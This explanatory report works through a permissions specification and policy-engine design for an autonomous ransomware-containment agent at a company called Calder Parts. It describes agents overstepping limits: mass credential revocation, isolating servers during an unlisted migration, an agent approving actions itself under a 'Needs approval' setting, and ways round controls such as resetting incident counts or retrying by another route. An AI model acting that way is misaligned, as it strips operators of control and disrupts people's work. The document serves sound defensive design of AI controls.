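Calder Parts has three asset classes (laptops, internal servers and critical servers), two time windows (normal operation and planned change) and three data levels (internal, confidential and sensitive personal). The company starts from the seven responses that *SecODD* gives as examples, which makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 7 = 126 combinations. Few people would review 126 rows with care, and a fourth asset class would add another 42. The company therefore writes a few broad rules and denies everything else by default.

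| Response | Agent acts alone | Agent needs approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observe | Everywhere (18) | |
| Alert | Everywhere (18) | |
| Throttle traffic | Laptops and internal servers in normal operation (6) | Everywhere else (12) |
| Isolate | Laptops in normal operation (3); internal servers in normal operation, unless they hold sensitive personal data (2) | Everywhere else (13) |
| Revoke an account's access | Nowhere | Everywhere (18) |
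| Terminate a process | Nowhere | Everywhere (18) |
| Modify policy | Nowhere | Nowhere |

The agent acts alone in 47 combinations and must ask in 61. The enforcement point refuses the other 18, which are all policy changes. In 36 of the 47, the agent can only watch and raise alerts, so it can disrupt somebody's work without asking in only 11.

Terminating a process destroys whatever it held in memory, even though it may look milder than isolating a whole computer. For the same reason, CISA's *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!*, a checklist from the American cybersecurity agency, warns against powering down infected machines unless there is no other way to disconnect them. The *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a practitioner's guide to granting authority to security agents, classes killing a process as a deletion and treats isolation as recoverable because the agent can reconnect the machine itself.

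The rest of the specification fills in the other fields.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Agent and owner | Containment agent version 3.2, with its own cryptographic key; the head of security operations answers for it |
| Assets | The three classes above; a machine missing from the inventory counts as critical |
| Times | The two windows above; if the change calendar is more than 15 minutes out of date, the agent assumes a planned change |
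| Data | The three levels above; unlabelled data counts as sensitive personal |
| Action catalogue | The first six responses in the table above |
| Evidence required | Within ten minutes, two signs of ransomware from separate sensors for a laptop, or three for a server |
| Action budget | Five laptops and one internal server per incident, after which the agent must ask |
| Approval | The on-call analyst; for revocation, the SOC supervisor and the identity manager together. Requests go by phone |
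| Emergency exception | If ten laptops show two signs each within ten minutes and the analyst does not answer for five, the agent may also isolate internal servers with sensitive personal data, and its budget rises to 50 laptops and three servers. This lapses after one hour |
| Override window | 30 minutes for a laptop, 15 for a server; if drills show less than 95 per cent success, the agent becomes advisory |
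| Rollback time | Staff can reconnect a laptop within 10 minutes and a server within 15, and rehearse this every quarter |
| Logging | Evidence, inventory and calendar entries used, software and rule versions, commands, approvals and overrides; kept for 400 days where the agent cannot alter them |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or when the model changes; every throttling or isolation then needs approval |
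| Halt | The SOC console, or a phone call to the network team, who disable the agent's key. Isolated machines stay isolated until a person checks them |

The emergency exception lets the agent act if an analyst doesn't answer, so an attacker who fakes an outbreak and keeps the analyst from answering could make the agent disconnect up to 50 laptops and three servers. The cap lets Calder Parts decide in advance whether it could accept that loss. Without a cap, the same trick might shut down the whole company.

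### Evidence and the action budget

*Calder's* evidence rule follows a principle in *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), a paper on delegating authority to AI agents: the more severe the action, the more confident the system must be that all the conditions for it hold. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among 100,000 events, a single alert meant a 9 per cent chance of a real attack. If a second, independent sensor is equally accurate, about 98 attacks and 10 harmless events will trigger both, so the chance of a real attack is 91 per cent when both sensors raise an alert. A third such sensor raises it to 99.9 per cent.

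Under the cost threshold from the first section, the agent could isolate laptops on weaker evidence. If isolating a healthy laptop costs £300 and waiting during a real attack costs £5,000, the agent should act alone when the probability of an attack is above about 6 per cent, so one alert would be enough. But it would then isolate ten healthy laptops for every infected one and could use up its budget before the real attack arrived. The threshold works for a single decision, so an organisation also has to check how many isolations the threshold would lead to.

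Caps like Calder's exist in practice. A sample entry in the *Security Autonomy Matrix* lets an agent with a good record isolate up to five workstations per incident, but requires a senior responder's approval for a server or a sixth workstation. Microsoft's tool for copying a company's user directory to its cloud service also has a cap. If a synchronisation would delete more than 500 objects, the tool stops before deleting any of them. Microsoft advises customers to adjust this default to their size, since it would never protect a company with only 450 accounts.

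Calder's agent, by contrast, carries out the first five isolations and then asks about the sixth. That suits ransomware, where disconnecting five infected laptops helps even if the others have to wait. It would suit deletions less well, because an unexpected batch of 600 probably means somebody has changed a setting by mistake, and carrying out the first 500 would do most of the damage.

A cap can also conflict with good incident response. If several systems or subnets seem affected, CISA advises defenders to take the network offline at the switch, the device that connects many machines. It also advises them to coordinate isolation, because an intruder who notices the response may spread the ransomware before the network goes down. Calder's agent disconnects laptops one at a time, which could alert the intruder. That risk matters less once files are being encrypted, but it is a good reason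 for the agent to call the analyst at its first isolation rather than its sixth.

### Ownership, approval and expiry

The first field names both an agent and a person because either can change. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a digitally signed mandate that ties an identified person or organisation to an agent's key, deployment and model version. A vendor then couldn't replace the model and keep the old permission, because the new version wouldn't match what the owner signed.

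Approval requests go by phone because intruders may be reading the company's messages. CISA gives the same reason for using a separate channel. The analyst also needs enough information to judge the request. *SecODD* would show the affected machines, the agent's uncertainty, the likely consequences and whether rollback is available.

The expiry rule comes from the *Security Autonomy Matrix*. When a permission expires, the agent needs human approval for the actions it covered until the accountable person renews it. This is safer than leaving the old permission in force or switching the agent off. It still leaves a gap if the permission expires during an attack on a Sunday night, so Calder Parts should set expiry dates on working days and warn the owner a few weeks ahead.

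Mavračić covers many of the same fields. A Policy Card has ten sections, including the rules, the deployment they apply to, monitoring, and how the card may change. Each rule allows an action, denies it or requires escalation. The validator checks that the company keeps logs for at least as long as the interval between reviews. If the company kept logs for 30 days and reviewed them every 90, the first 60 days of logs would be gone by each review. None of the ten sections is specifically for action budgets, rollback times or halting the agent, probably because the format also has to serve banks and hospitals. A defence team would have to add these as conditions or thresholds.

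### Shared names for actions

Calder's catalogue lists one action as "isolate", but one security product might label it "quarantine" and another "network containment". According to Lazer and colleagues, Knack and Burke's requirements for irreversible actions include shared vocabularies, explicit authorisation boundaries, auditable logs and clear escalation protocols.

OpenC2 (Open Command and Control) provides one such vocabulary. OASIS, a standards organisation, publishes it as a language for sending commands to security tools from different makers. Six of its 20 actions mainly gather information or evidence: scan, locate, query, investigate, copy and detonate (run a suspicious file in a sealed environment). The other 14 change something: deny, contain, allow, start, stop, restart, cancel, set, update, redirect, create, delete, restore and remediate.

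Every command pairs an action with a target. Isolating a laptop becomes "contain" with a device as the target, and terminating a process becomes "stop" with a process. Others of Calder's responses fit less well:

- Throttling a laptop's traffic and rewriting a company-wide firewall policy could both be "set", although Calder's agent may do the first and never the second.
- Revoking an account's access could be "deny", but the basic list of targets has no user account. OpenC2 lets developers add targets, though not actions, so two products might add accounts in different ways.
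- An alert is not an action at all, and OpenC2 has a separate type of message for notifications.

The catalogue should list pairs of actions and targets, with limits on the target. "Deny" can apply to a single internet address or a range, and a range with the suffix /8 contains nearly 17 million addresses. An agent permitted to block "an address range" could cut off a large part of the internet by choosing the wrong suffix.

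The specification also needs to cover time limits, because a command with no start time, end time or duration takes effect at once and lasts for ever. For a blocked address, the catalogue can require a duration of, say, 24 hours. Automatically reconnecting an infected laptop would be dangerous, so Calder Parts leaves the duration of its isolation open and makes a person responsible for ending it.

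OpenC2 does not determine whether an action is allowed. Its designers assume that someone has already decided to act and authorised the sender, so the enforcement point has to check the permissions specification before the command goes out. The OpenC2 technical committee approved version 1.0 as a committee specification in 2019 and version 2.0 as a draft in May 2024. According to the committee's publication history, which runs to March 2025, none of its work had reached the top level, OASIS Standard.

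The list also indicates how much a catalogue may eventually have to cover. Lohn and colleagues compared the list with the actions available in four gyms used to train defence agents and found that the gyms covered only a small fraction of it. They added that the true fraction was even smaller because each name on the list stands for many possible actions.

### A migration mistaken for ransomware

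*SecODD* tests its framework on two imagined failures. In one, a critical application server renames thousands of files as part of an approved migration. An agent sees this and cuts the server off the network, ends its sessions and freezes the account its software runs under, so customers needlessly lose a service.

The framework's audit finds that the agent acted outside its envelope, because nobody had included the migration window. Logging, human override and rollback all pass. The organisation is mostly responsible because it did not tell the agent about the planned change, but the supplier should also have tested how the agent reacts to such changes. Kang, Yun and Choi would limit the agent to giving advice whenever change information is missing, require two independent signs of ransomware, and suspend the agent's authority after repeated false alarms on the same class of machine.

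These passes and failures rest on the researchers' assumptions that the logs were complete and the override fast enough, not on measurements. Their decision to put the agent in the reversible state is also doubtful, because freezing a critical program's account is their own example of a high-impact action. Under the high-impact rules, two people would have had to approve the freeze, and the human-override test might have failed. The *Security Autonomy Matrix* treats a combined action like this one as strictly as its strictest part.

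Calder's specification would stop this accident at the first step, because the agent needs approval to isolate a critical server. An analyst who phoned the migration team would learn what was happening.

A harder case is an internal file server with a migration that nobody entered in the calendar. The calendar appears up to date, so the agent assumes normal operation. One sensor reports mass file renaming. Another reports that a script is deleting the server's shadow copies, the automatic snapshots from which Windows can restore files. A third detects unusual traffic to another server. CISA lists the misuse of shadow-copy tools and unexpected communication between machines among the signs to look for, but a migration can cause all three signals.

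The agent therefore has its three signs and isolates the server. The 99.9 per cent estimate was based on harmless events triggering the sensors independently, but here one harmless event triggered them all. The action budget limits the damage to one server. If the analyst responds within the 15-minute override window and rollback takes another 15 minutes, the outage lasts about half an hour.

### A mass account lockout

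The other scenario involves one-time login codes, which a phone and a server each calculate from a shared secret and the current time. Maintenance causes a server's clock to drift, so valid codes stop working. The agent misclassifies the burst of failed logins as credential stuffing (attackers trying stolen passwords in bulk) and revokes every credential in the organisation.

*SecODD* fails the agent on both its envelope and human oversight, since the agent escalated only after acting. The remedies are to bar the agent from autonomous mass revocation, require two approvals for high-impact actions on identities, and restrict the agent to advice or halt it during maintenance or a clock fault. The agent could still suggest gentler measures, such as limiting the rate of login attempts, asking users for extra proof of identity or blocking only the source of the failures.

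Calder's specification blocks the original error because the SOC supervisor and the identity manager must both approve any revocation. Two approvals offer less protection if both people rely on the same misleading alert, so the request should show them whether the server clocks agree and whether any maintenance is under way. The specification also needs a new line exempting a few emergency administrator accounts from revocation. Without it, a mass lockout could include the people who have to reverse it.

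Ordinary automation, rather than an AI agent, caused a similar problem for Microsoft's customers in April 2025. Microsoft discovered that it had been recording some users' short-lived login tokens. When it cancelled the tokens as a precaution, it accidentally generated alerts that those users' credentials might have leaked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes an administrator who found an account blocked on a Saturday morning and had to reset the password. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports mass lockouts across many organisations and conflicting explanations from Microsoft.

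A rule requiring a second, independent sign would have stopped a customer's own agent from acting on those alerts, but not Microsoft's service, because a customer's specification doesn't bind the provider. An organisation should therefore list the automatic actions that its suppliers can take on its accounts and machines, including those it can't control.

### Putting a number on accountability

*SecODD* also offers a formula for how strongly an incident points to the organisation that deployed the agent. In simplified notation:

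*L* = α*O* + β(1 − *P*_int) + γ*M*

*O* is 1 if the action was outside the envelope and 0 if it was inside. *M* is 1 if investigators find a material failure of one of the seven conditions, and 0 otherwise. Policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ.

The weights might be 50, 30 and 20, for example. In the migration scenario, *O* is 1, *M* is 0 and the chance of an override might be 96 per cent, so *L* = 50 + 30 × 0.04 = 51.2. In the lockout scenario, a 10 per cent chance of an override gives 50 + 30 × 0.9 = 77. If the late escalation also counts as failing the second condition, *L* rises to 97. Counting it is debatable, because the formula would then penalise the same failure twice.

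The results also depend heavily on the weights. With weights of 20, 60 and 20, the migration scores 22.4 and the lockout 74 before any penalty for failed conditions. That makes the lockout more than three times as serious as the migration, compared with one and a half times under the first set of weights. Kang, Yun and Choi acknowledge that the weights and pass marks need calibrating by sector, using data from shadow mode, override drills and real incidents. They also say that *L* is not a way to calculate damages, and it does not measure how much harm the action did.

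A bigger problem is that an organisation can lower its score by writing a looser envelope. If the company in the migration scenario had authorised its agent to isolate critical servers at any time, *O* would be 0 and *L* would fall from 51.2 to 1.2 for the same outage. Independent evaluation, the third of the seven conditions, might catch an envelope that is too loose, but only if the evaluators judge whether the limits are sensible as well as whether the agent stays within them.

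The migration at Calder Parts was missing from the calendar, so the agent appeared to be acting during normal operation and inside its envelope when it was actually acting during a change and outside it. *L* is about 1 or about 51, depending on which version the investigators use. A specification should settle this beforehand. The fairest approach is probably to judge the agent by the records it had and the organisation by whether those records were right.

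### Records of assets and planned changes

The envelope depends on the accuracy of the information that places each machine in it. Calder's agent has to look up an asset class, a time window and a data level before every action. If each record is correct 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, about one decision in seven will use at least one wrong record. Many of those errors will be harmless, but some will classify a critical server as an ordinary one.

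Calder's defaults treat a machine that is missing from the inventory as critical and require the agent to ask before isolating it. They don't help when a record is present but wrong. They also carry a risk, because forgotten machines are often badly maintained, and ransomware could spread from one while the agent waits for approval. CISA recommends preparing a list of critical systems in advance so that staff know what to restore first, and the same list can supply the asset classes.

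Attackers can exploit the records too. Calder's agent must ask before it throttles or isolates anything during a planned change, so an intruder who can edit the change calendar could add a false migration and gain the time it takes an analyst to respond. Calder Parts should restrict who can edit the calendar and require a second person to confirm any urgent entry. The agent should also call the analyst whenever a new entry covers a machine that already shows signs of attack.

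## Writing permissions in a form that software can check

People can read Calder's tables, but an enforcement point needs rules that always produce the same decision from the same facts. Software called a policy engine applies these rules. Writing them takes effort, but it exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a table.

### How a policy engine handles a request

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype engine called AgenticRei. Software between the agent and its tools intercepts each call and reduces it to an agent, an action and a target. The engine compares these with its rules, without involving the agent's language model, and returns permit, prohibit or, when no rule applies, a default denial. A timeout or internal error also produces a denial. The intercepting software then runs the call or sends back a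 refusal.

A defence agent's permissions also need an option between allowing and denying an action. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of whether teams of agents stay within what a user authorised, includes a monitor that can allow a call, deny it or require confirmation. Each confirmation covers one rule and one scope, so an analyst who approves isolating one server has not approved isolating another.

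The answer usually depends on context too. Calder's engine needs the asset class from the inventory, the time window from the change calendar and the evidence from the sensor records, and it should fetch these facts itself. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) warn against relying on facts supplied by the model that the rules are meant to control. Otherwise, a tricked agent could report three signs of ransomware when the sensors had found one.

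In plain logic, Calder's rule for internal servers looks like this:

Allow *isolate*(*x*) if

- class(*x*) = internal server, and
- window = normal operation, and
- data(*x*) ≠ sensitive personal, and
- signs(*x*, last ten minutes) ≥ 3, and
- internal servers already isolated in this incident < 1.

Any other request to isolate an internal server requires approval. Suppose the agent makes two requests in one night:

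| Condition | 02:10, file server with confidential data | 02:25, personnel server with sensitive personal data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal server | Yes | Yes |
| Normal operation | Yes | Yes |
| No sensitive personal data | Yes | No |
| At least three signs | Yes (3) | Yes (4) |
| No internal server isolated yet | Yes (0) | No (1) |
| Answer | Allow | Require approval |

Either failed condition alone would have sent the second request to the analyst. The engine should show both, because an analyst who sees only the data level might not realise that the file server is already offline.

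Writing the rule this way forces the writer to decide whether the agent may ask for approval when it has only two of the three signs required for a server. The original specification left this open. The rule above lets the agent ask, which seems sensible because an analyst may have information that the sensors don't provide. A company worried about too many night calls might deny the request instead.

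Even a perfect rule fails if the facts are wrong. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, separate the two sources of error:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(facts wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts)

A better policy language or a mathematical proof can reduce only the last term. If one decision in seven uses a wrong record, as estimated earlier for Calder, the company would probably gain more from correcting its inventory than from buying a better engine.

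### When rules disagree

Suppose one rule permits the agent to isolate laptops and another forbids it to isolate anything in the warehouse during stocktaking. Both rules apply to a warehouse laptop during stocktaking. In Cedar, Amazon's policy language, a prohibition always overrides a permission, so the laptop stays connected. According to Joshi and colleagues, Open Policy Agent, a widely used engine whose policy language is Rego, resolves such conflicts by the order in which it loads the rules. This is riskier because someone could change the outcome by rearranging files.

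Large organisations also need to combine whole policies. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, introduce a language called MAPL, in which a policy consists of allowed resources *R*, denied resources *D* and constraints *C*. A team's policy can extend a department's, which can extend the organisation's. The engine combines any two of them as follows:

- *R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, so both policies must allow a resource
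- *D* = *D*₁ ∪ *D*₂, so either policy can deny it
- *C* = the tighter of *C*₁ and *C*₂

Suppose Calder's warehouse team writes its own policy under the company's:

| | Company | Warehouse team | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May isolate | Laptops and internal servers | Laptops and critical servers | Laptops |
| Must never touch | Firewall rules | Laptops that run the stock scanners | Both |
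| Laptops per incident | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The team has protected its scanners and ruled out internal servers, but its attempts to add critical servers and double the cap had no effect. Adding more layers can't loosen the permissions either, because each new policy can only remove items from the allowed set and add items to the denied set. Tripathi and colleagues combine policies in much the same way, and also accumulate requirements for approval and evidence. They prove that the combined policy is the least restrictive one that satisfies both inputs.

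Calder would have to be careful with numeric limits, because MAPL takes the smaller of two, which is right for a cap but wrong for a minimum. If the company requires two signs of ransomware and the team requires three, MAPL would require only two. The team would have to express its requirement differently, for example by requiring a signed record that a third sensor has confirmed the attack.

A missing policy is more dangerous because in MAPL it adds no constraint. If an administrator accidentally deletes the warehouse file, the agent is again allowed to isolate internal servers and can also disconnect the stock scanners. AgenticRei is safer here because it denies requests when something fails. A company using MAPL could get a similar effect by listing the layers it expects and refusing every disruptive action when one is missing.

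Emergencies are also hard to handle because Rajagopalan and Rao ban overrides, which would break their guarantees. Administrators instead create a temporary group with an end time. One example lasts two hours and requires approval from the chief information security officer (CISO). But a temporary group's policy also combines with the others by intersection, so it can't allow more than the company-wide policy does. Calder's emergency exception raises the cap from five laptops to 50. The company-wide policy would therefore have to allow 50, with the ordinary cap of five in a lower layer that doesn't apply to the emergency group. Anyone who can add the agent to that group could then raise its cap to 50.

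AgenticRei allows exceptions more directly, by letting a policy's author state that one named permission takes priority over one named prohibition. In Joshi and colleagues' example, an organisation forbids agents to export regulated data, but an agent may do so if it presents a credential from the compliance authority named in the policy. However, a team able to write such priorities could widen the company's policy. Joshi and colleagues list as an open problem how to let a lower authority extend its parent's rules without overriding them. Until someone solves it, Calder Parts could allow teams only to narrow the company's policy and keep all priorities in the top layer, where the head of security operations approves them.

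### Duties before and after an action

Permissions often come with duties. A company may let an agent install software on condition that it tells the CISO afterwards. Deontic logic, the logic of permission, prohibition and obligation, can express the permission and the duty in one policy. AgenticRei uses a deontic language called Rei, which also has dispensations that release an agent from a duty.

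For Calder, a rule might permit the agent to isolate an internal server and oblige it to call the on-call analyst within two minutes. A dispensation could waive the call if the analyst has already joined the incident. Joshi and colleagues say that Rego and Cedar have no construct for obligations, so a policy writer would have to write a separate rule that checks for the call and link it to the permission by hand. XACML, another policy language, can attach an obligation to a decision but doesn't track whether it is fulfilled.

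AgenticRei records the duty before it returns the result of the action, and raises an alert if the deadline passes. However, it relies on the agent to carry out the duty and can't guarantee that the agent will. If an attacker has tricked the agent into isolating the wrong server, the agent may not make the phone call either. The enforcement software could easily place the call itself, and Calder Parts should probably do it that way.

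Some duties must be completed before the agent acts. For example, investigators may want a copy of a process's memory before the agent terminates it. MAPL handles this with attestations, which are signed records that a step has finished. In one of Rajagopalan and Rao's examples, an agent can email a report only after the analysis and report-writing steps have each produced an attestation. Calder could require an attestation from the memory-copying tool before any termination. The attestation would show that the tool ran, but not that the copy was usable.

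Rei can also reason about classes. Joshi and colleagues write a single prohibition on reading protected health information, and it covers a patient's treatment plan because treatment plans are recorded as a kind of health information. Similarly, a rule about critical servers could cover Calder's new payment server as soon as staff classify it as one. Staff don't have to update the rules, but a classification error changes the agent's permissions.

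### Limits that depend on earlier actions

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that existing engines suit agents poorly because they consider each request in isolation. They can't assess a whole plan before it starts, don't take earlier requests into account, check only the latest requester and return only yes or no. They also have no built-in way to express that an agent may pass on only part of its authority.

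Calder's server rule already requires memory, since the engine must know how many servers the agent has isolated. Somebody could supply the count as another fact, but if two requests arrive together, the engine may read a count of zero for both and allow both. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, recommend checking and reserving the remaining allowance in one indivisible step. The first request would then use up the allowance of one server before the engine considers the second.

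Timeouts complicate the count because an agent that sends an isolation command and gets no reply can't tell whether the server is offline. Zhou and Zhang advise keeping the allowance reserved until the service confirms the outcome, and giving every retry the same identifier so that the service can spot duplicates. This works for ordinary software, which repeats the same command, but after a timeout a language-model agent may instead try to disconnect the server at the network switch, under a new identifier. Similarly, Calder's halt procedure disables the agent's key but doesn't cancel a command that the security product has already accepted.

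The word "incident" also needs a definition. If the agent decides when a new incident begins, it can reset its own count. An analyst or the SOC's ticketing system should open incidents, and a nightly cap could limit the total across all of them.

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, built a policy language for permissions that an agent uses up. They found that making a permission broader can stop legitimate work. Suppose an agent has two permissions, and the engine always uses the first that fits:

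1. Isolate one internal server.
2. Isolate one laptop.

At first, the agent can isolate a laptop and then a server. An administrator then broadens the first permission to "one internal server or laptop". Isolating a laptop now uses up the first permission, and the second doesn't cover servers, so the engine blocks the agent from isolating a server next, a useful response that the old rules allowed. The edit also lets the agent isolate two laptops, an unwanted response that the old rules prevented.

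Shivakumar and colleagues check for the blocked response by comparing the old and new permissions after every possible sequence of requests. Of their 51 test revisions, the checks approved all 21 that kept existing workflows intact and none of the 30 that broke one. An approved revision may still be unsafe. For example, raising a quota from one to two keeps every old workflow but also permits a second action that the organisation may not want. The proofs also assume that the engine handles one call at a time. A failed call still uses up the allowance, and under that rule one failed command would exhaust Calder's server budget and send the next request to the analyst.

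Actions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Surapani and colleagues give the example of reading a sensitive file and then sending an email. They reviewed 89 sources and found no family of mechanisms that fully covered this kind of accumulation. They focused mainly on information, but disruption accumulates in the same way. If two internal servers back each other up, isolating one is tolerable, but isolating both stops the service. Calder could add a rule that forbids isolating a machine whose backup is already offline, but its inventory would then have to record which machines are paired.

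### Delegation and partial permission

A defence agent may divide its work among sub-agents. A SOC supervisor might instruct a coordinating agent, which asks a containment agent to isolate a machine. An engine that receives only the containment agent's identity can't determine who that agent is acting for. Tallam proposes checking the whole chain and allowing only actions for which every member has unexpired permission. If the coordinator isn't authorised to isolate a critical server, the request fails even if the supervisor is.

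*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents. A new sub-agent receives only the subset of permissions that the check has approved, and text planted by an attacker can't add to that subset. But narrowing permissions this way doesn't enforce a shared limit. If a coordinator that may isolate one server gives two sub-agents permission to isolate one each, each can stay within its own limit while together they take two servers offline. To prevent this, the sub-agents need to draw on one shared count.

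Some requests also need an answer other than yes or no. Suppose the agent asks to isolate eight infected laptops in one command. Approving it would break the cap of five, while refusing it would leave all eight connected. Tallam adds six outcomes: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. The engine could narrow the command to five laptops and escalate the other three to the analyst. It could modify a request to block an address by adding a 24-hour limit, or defer an isolation until the change calendar is up to date. The engine has to tell the agent what it changed, or the agent will plan its next step as if all eight laptops were offline.

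### Whether the controls match the policy

Suppose Calder's rules are correct and the engine applies them correctly. The agent still acts through an account on a security product, and that account has permissions of its own. Zhou and Zhang express the required relationship as a fidelity condition:

α(ℰ(M(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

*P* is the approved policy, and M(*P*) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement it. ℰ is the set of all effects those controls allow, and α translates these effects into the policy's own terms. ⟦*P*⟧ is everything the policy permits. The installed controls must allow only what the approved policy permits.

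Zhou and Zhang use email to show how a credential can allow more than the policy does. A user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service would accept this credential as valid and deliver any message to anyone.

Calder Parts could make the same mistake. Suppose the security product offers only one kind of key for isolation, and it covers every machine. The key works in all 18 combinations of asset, time window and data level, but Calder's policy lets the agent isolate without approval in only five. If every command has to pass through the engine, the engine blocks unapproved isolation in the other 13. But if the agent holds the key and can contact the product directly, an intruder who controls the agent can disconnect all eight critical servers, and the product will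 accept each command as valid.

One remedy is to use a separate key for each class of machine. Another is to keep the key with an intermediary that uses it only for approved commands. Zhou and Zhang found this arrangement in several recent systems. Surapani and colleagues describe a related weakness in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a platform for running agents. An agent that calls another agent uses the permissions of its own role rather than a narrower set derived from the user's task.

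Software can check the fidelity condition only if the policy and the effects both use a sufficiently simple formal language, the translation between them covers every possible effect, and the agent cannot bypass the controls. Comparing 18 combinations is easy, but Calder's action budget is harder to check because the check has to cover sequences of actions.

The check also needs an accurate account of what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which list the resources a tool may touch, the data it may send and the changes it may make. The check misses violations if a contract omits an effect, and blocks legitimate work if it lists effects the tool can't have. Contracts also need updating when a tool changes. For example, the vendor might change its "isolate" command so that it also logs the user out of every account. The command would keep its name but would now revoke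 access, which Calder's agent may never do alone.

Even controls that block every action satisfy the fidelity condition, so an organisation must separately test whether the agent can still do its job. Meeting the condition also does not show that the approved policy was what the organisation wanted.

### Rules derived from ordinary language

Writing formal rules is slow, and many developers would prefer users to describe what they want in ordinary words. Such descriptions leave out many limits, which a person or a system then has to fill in. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and doesn't settle whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. "Contain the ransomware" leaves open which servers the agent may take offline and for how long.

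Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 systems that let users set permissions for AI agents. They sorted the ways of producing the internal rules into four main kinds:

| Method | Where the rules come from |
| --- | --- |
| AI-predicted | A model guesses them from the task or context |
| AI-compiled | A model translates the user's written policy |
| Deterministic | Ordinary software translates the user's choices |
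| Exact | The user writes the rules that the system applies |

Twelve of the reviewed systems required little effort from users, 11 had a formal basis for their rules, and 12 enforced their rules deterministically, without a language model judging each action. No system had all three qualities, and none had enforcement software that had been formally verified.

The trade-off is less severe for a company than for the individual users in this comparison. A person who wants help with email won't spend a day writing rules, but Calder Parts can justify spending several days, because one specification covers 968 machines and lasts for 90 days. It should therefore accept more work before it gives up formal rules or deterministic enforcement.

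Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most asked for approval frequently or let a language model approve actions. Under a Claude setting labelled "Needs approval", the chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft. The same behaviour in a SOC would be serious because the analyst would believe that no server could go offline without a phone call. The products' settings may have changed since the tests.

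Surapani and colleagues raise a deeper objection to rules that a model writes. If the agent's own model turns a request into a policy, it is setting the limits on itself. An attacker who can influence the model may then get it to write a broader policy, and the enforcement point will apply that policy faithfully. They suggest three remedies:

- The user reviews a readable version of the rules, which takes attention.
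- The organisation approves templates for common tasks in advance, which sacrifices flexibility.
- Researchers develop a formal way to derive rules from ordinary language, which doesn't yet exist with any guarantee.

Two designs weaken the circularity by separating the jobs. In *MasDrift*, a separate authorisation agent writes the policy after reading only the user's request and the list of tools, so it never sees the web pages or messages where an attacker might hide instructions. The system in *Authority Is Not a String* fixes the permissions before the session begins, and the model can't approve its own requests for more.

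Separation helps less if the request comes from an attacker. A defence agent often starts work because of an alert, which may contain a file name, a web address or an email subject line that the attacker wrote. A model that derives permissions from the alert would be reading the attacker's text while deciding what the agent may do. Calder should settle the rules before any incident, and it can use its existing playbooks as templates.

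Rules written by hand can also be wrong. *SecODD*'s emergency rule could never admit the production server it was meant to cover. Shivakumar and colleagues found that one of their own examples restricted who could receive a public report but not where its contents came from, so the agent could send the wrong text to a permitted recipient.

A model can still save time by drafting the rules. Joshi and colleagues suggest using one to translate written requirements into Rei and then verifying the result formally. Calder Parts could have a model draft the rules from its specification, then run them on all 126 combinations and compare the answers with its original table. A person would review every difference, and test cases for the budgets and time limits, before anyone installed the rules. The model could make mistakes in the draft, but it would have no part in later decisions.

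### Security, usefulness and delay in tests

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system stopped every attack in 174 test cases without a false alarm. The tests included reconstructions of two known attacks, one on OpenAI's Atlas browser and one on GitHub's tool server for agents. The result shows that rules outside the model can stop an attack that has already manipulated the model. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because the designers chose the cases and Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, which develops the system. The tests also depended on suitable policies. For example, somebody has to write a rule that denies access to credential files before the system can use it to stop an agent from stealing them.

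Tripathi and colleagues got less tidy results. Their system intervened on 94.8 per cent of events that violated policy, a rate at which about 52 of every 1,000 violations would get through. Agents completed 86.9 per cent of their tasks. The researchers suggest that the remaining failures may be due to incorrect facts, such as misclassified documents and outdated descriptions of tools. This explanation fits the error formula above.

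The completion rate is hard to interpret by itself, because some tasks may have failed for reasons unrelated to the rules. A better measure is the share of legitimate requests that an engine refuses, which Surapani and colleagues say studies almost always omit. This figure matters a great deal for a defence agent, because an attacker can continue if the engine wrongly refuses an isolation request. The designers of these systems also had business tasks in mind, such as sending reports and making payments, so the percentages may not carry over to a network under attack.

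Delay looks like a smaller problem. The last column below shows how long it would take to run 50 checks one after another, which is enough checks to cover every laptop in Calder's emergency budget.

| Check | Delay per request | 50 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tallam's policy engine | Under 10 microseconds | Under half a millisecond |
| Rajagopalan and Rao's system, without a language model | Under 1 millisecond | Under 50 milliseconds |
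| Joshi and colleagues' prototype | Under 10 milliseconds | Under half a second |
| A language-model check in Rajagopalan and Rao's system | 150 to 500 milliseconds | 7.5 to 25 seconds |

Even 25 seconds is short compared with the twenty minutes an analyst may need to wake up and read the evidence. For most containment on an office network, response time will depend far more on how many requests need approval than on which engine is used. A language-model check would be too slow for a power grid that has to isolate a substation within milliseconds.

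Surapani and colleagues expect fuller checks, which also consider the task and where each piece of information came from, to take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. They suggest using a quick check for familiar, low-risk requests and the full check for the rest. An attacker could exploit this by provoking many borderline requests, so that the full check falls behind and a genuine isolation request has to wait. Calder Parts could reduce that risk by giving containment requests their own queue.

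## Simulation experiments on defenders trained to stay within limits

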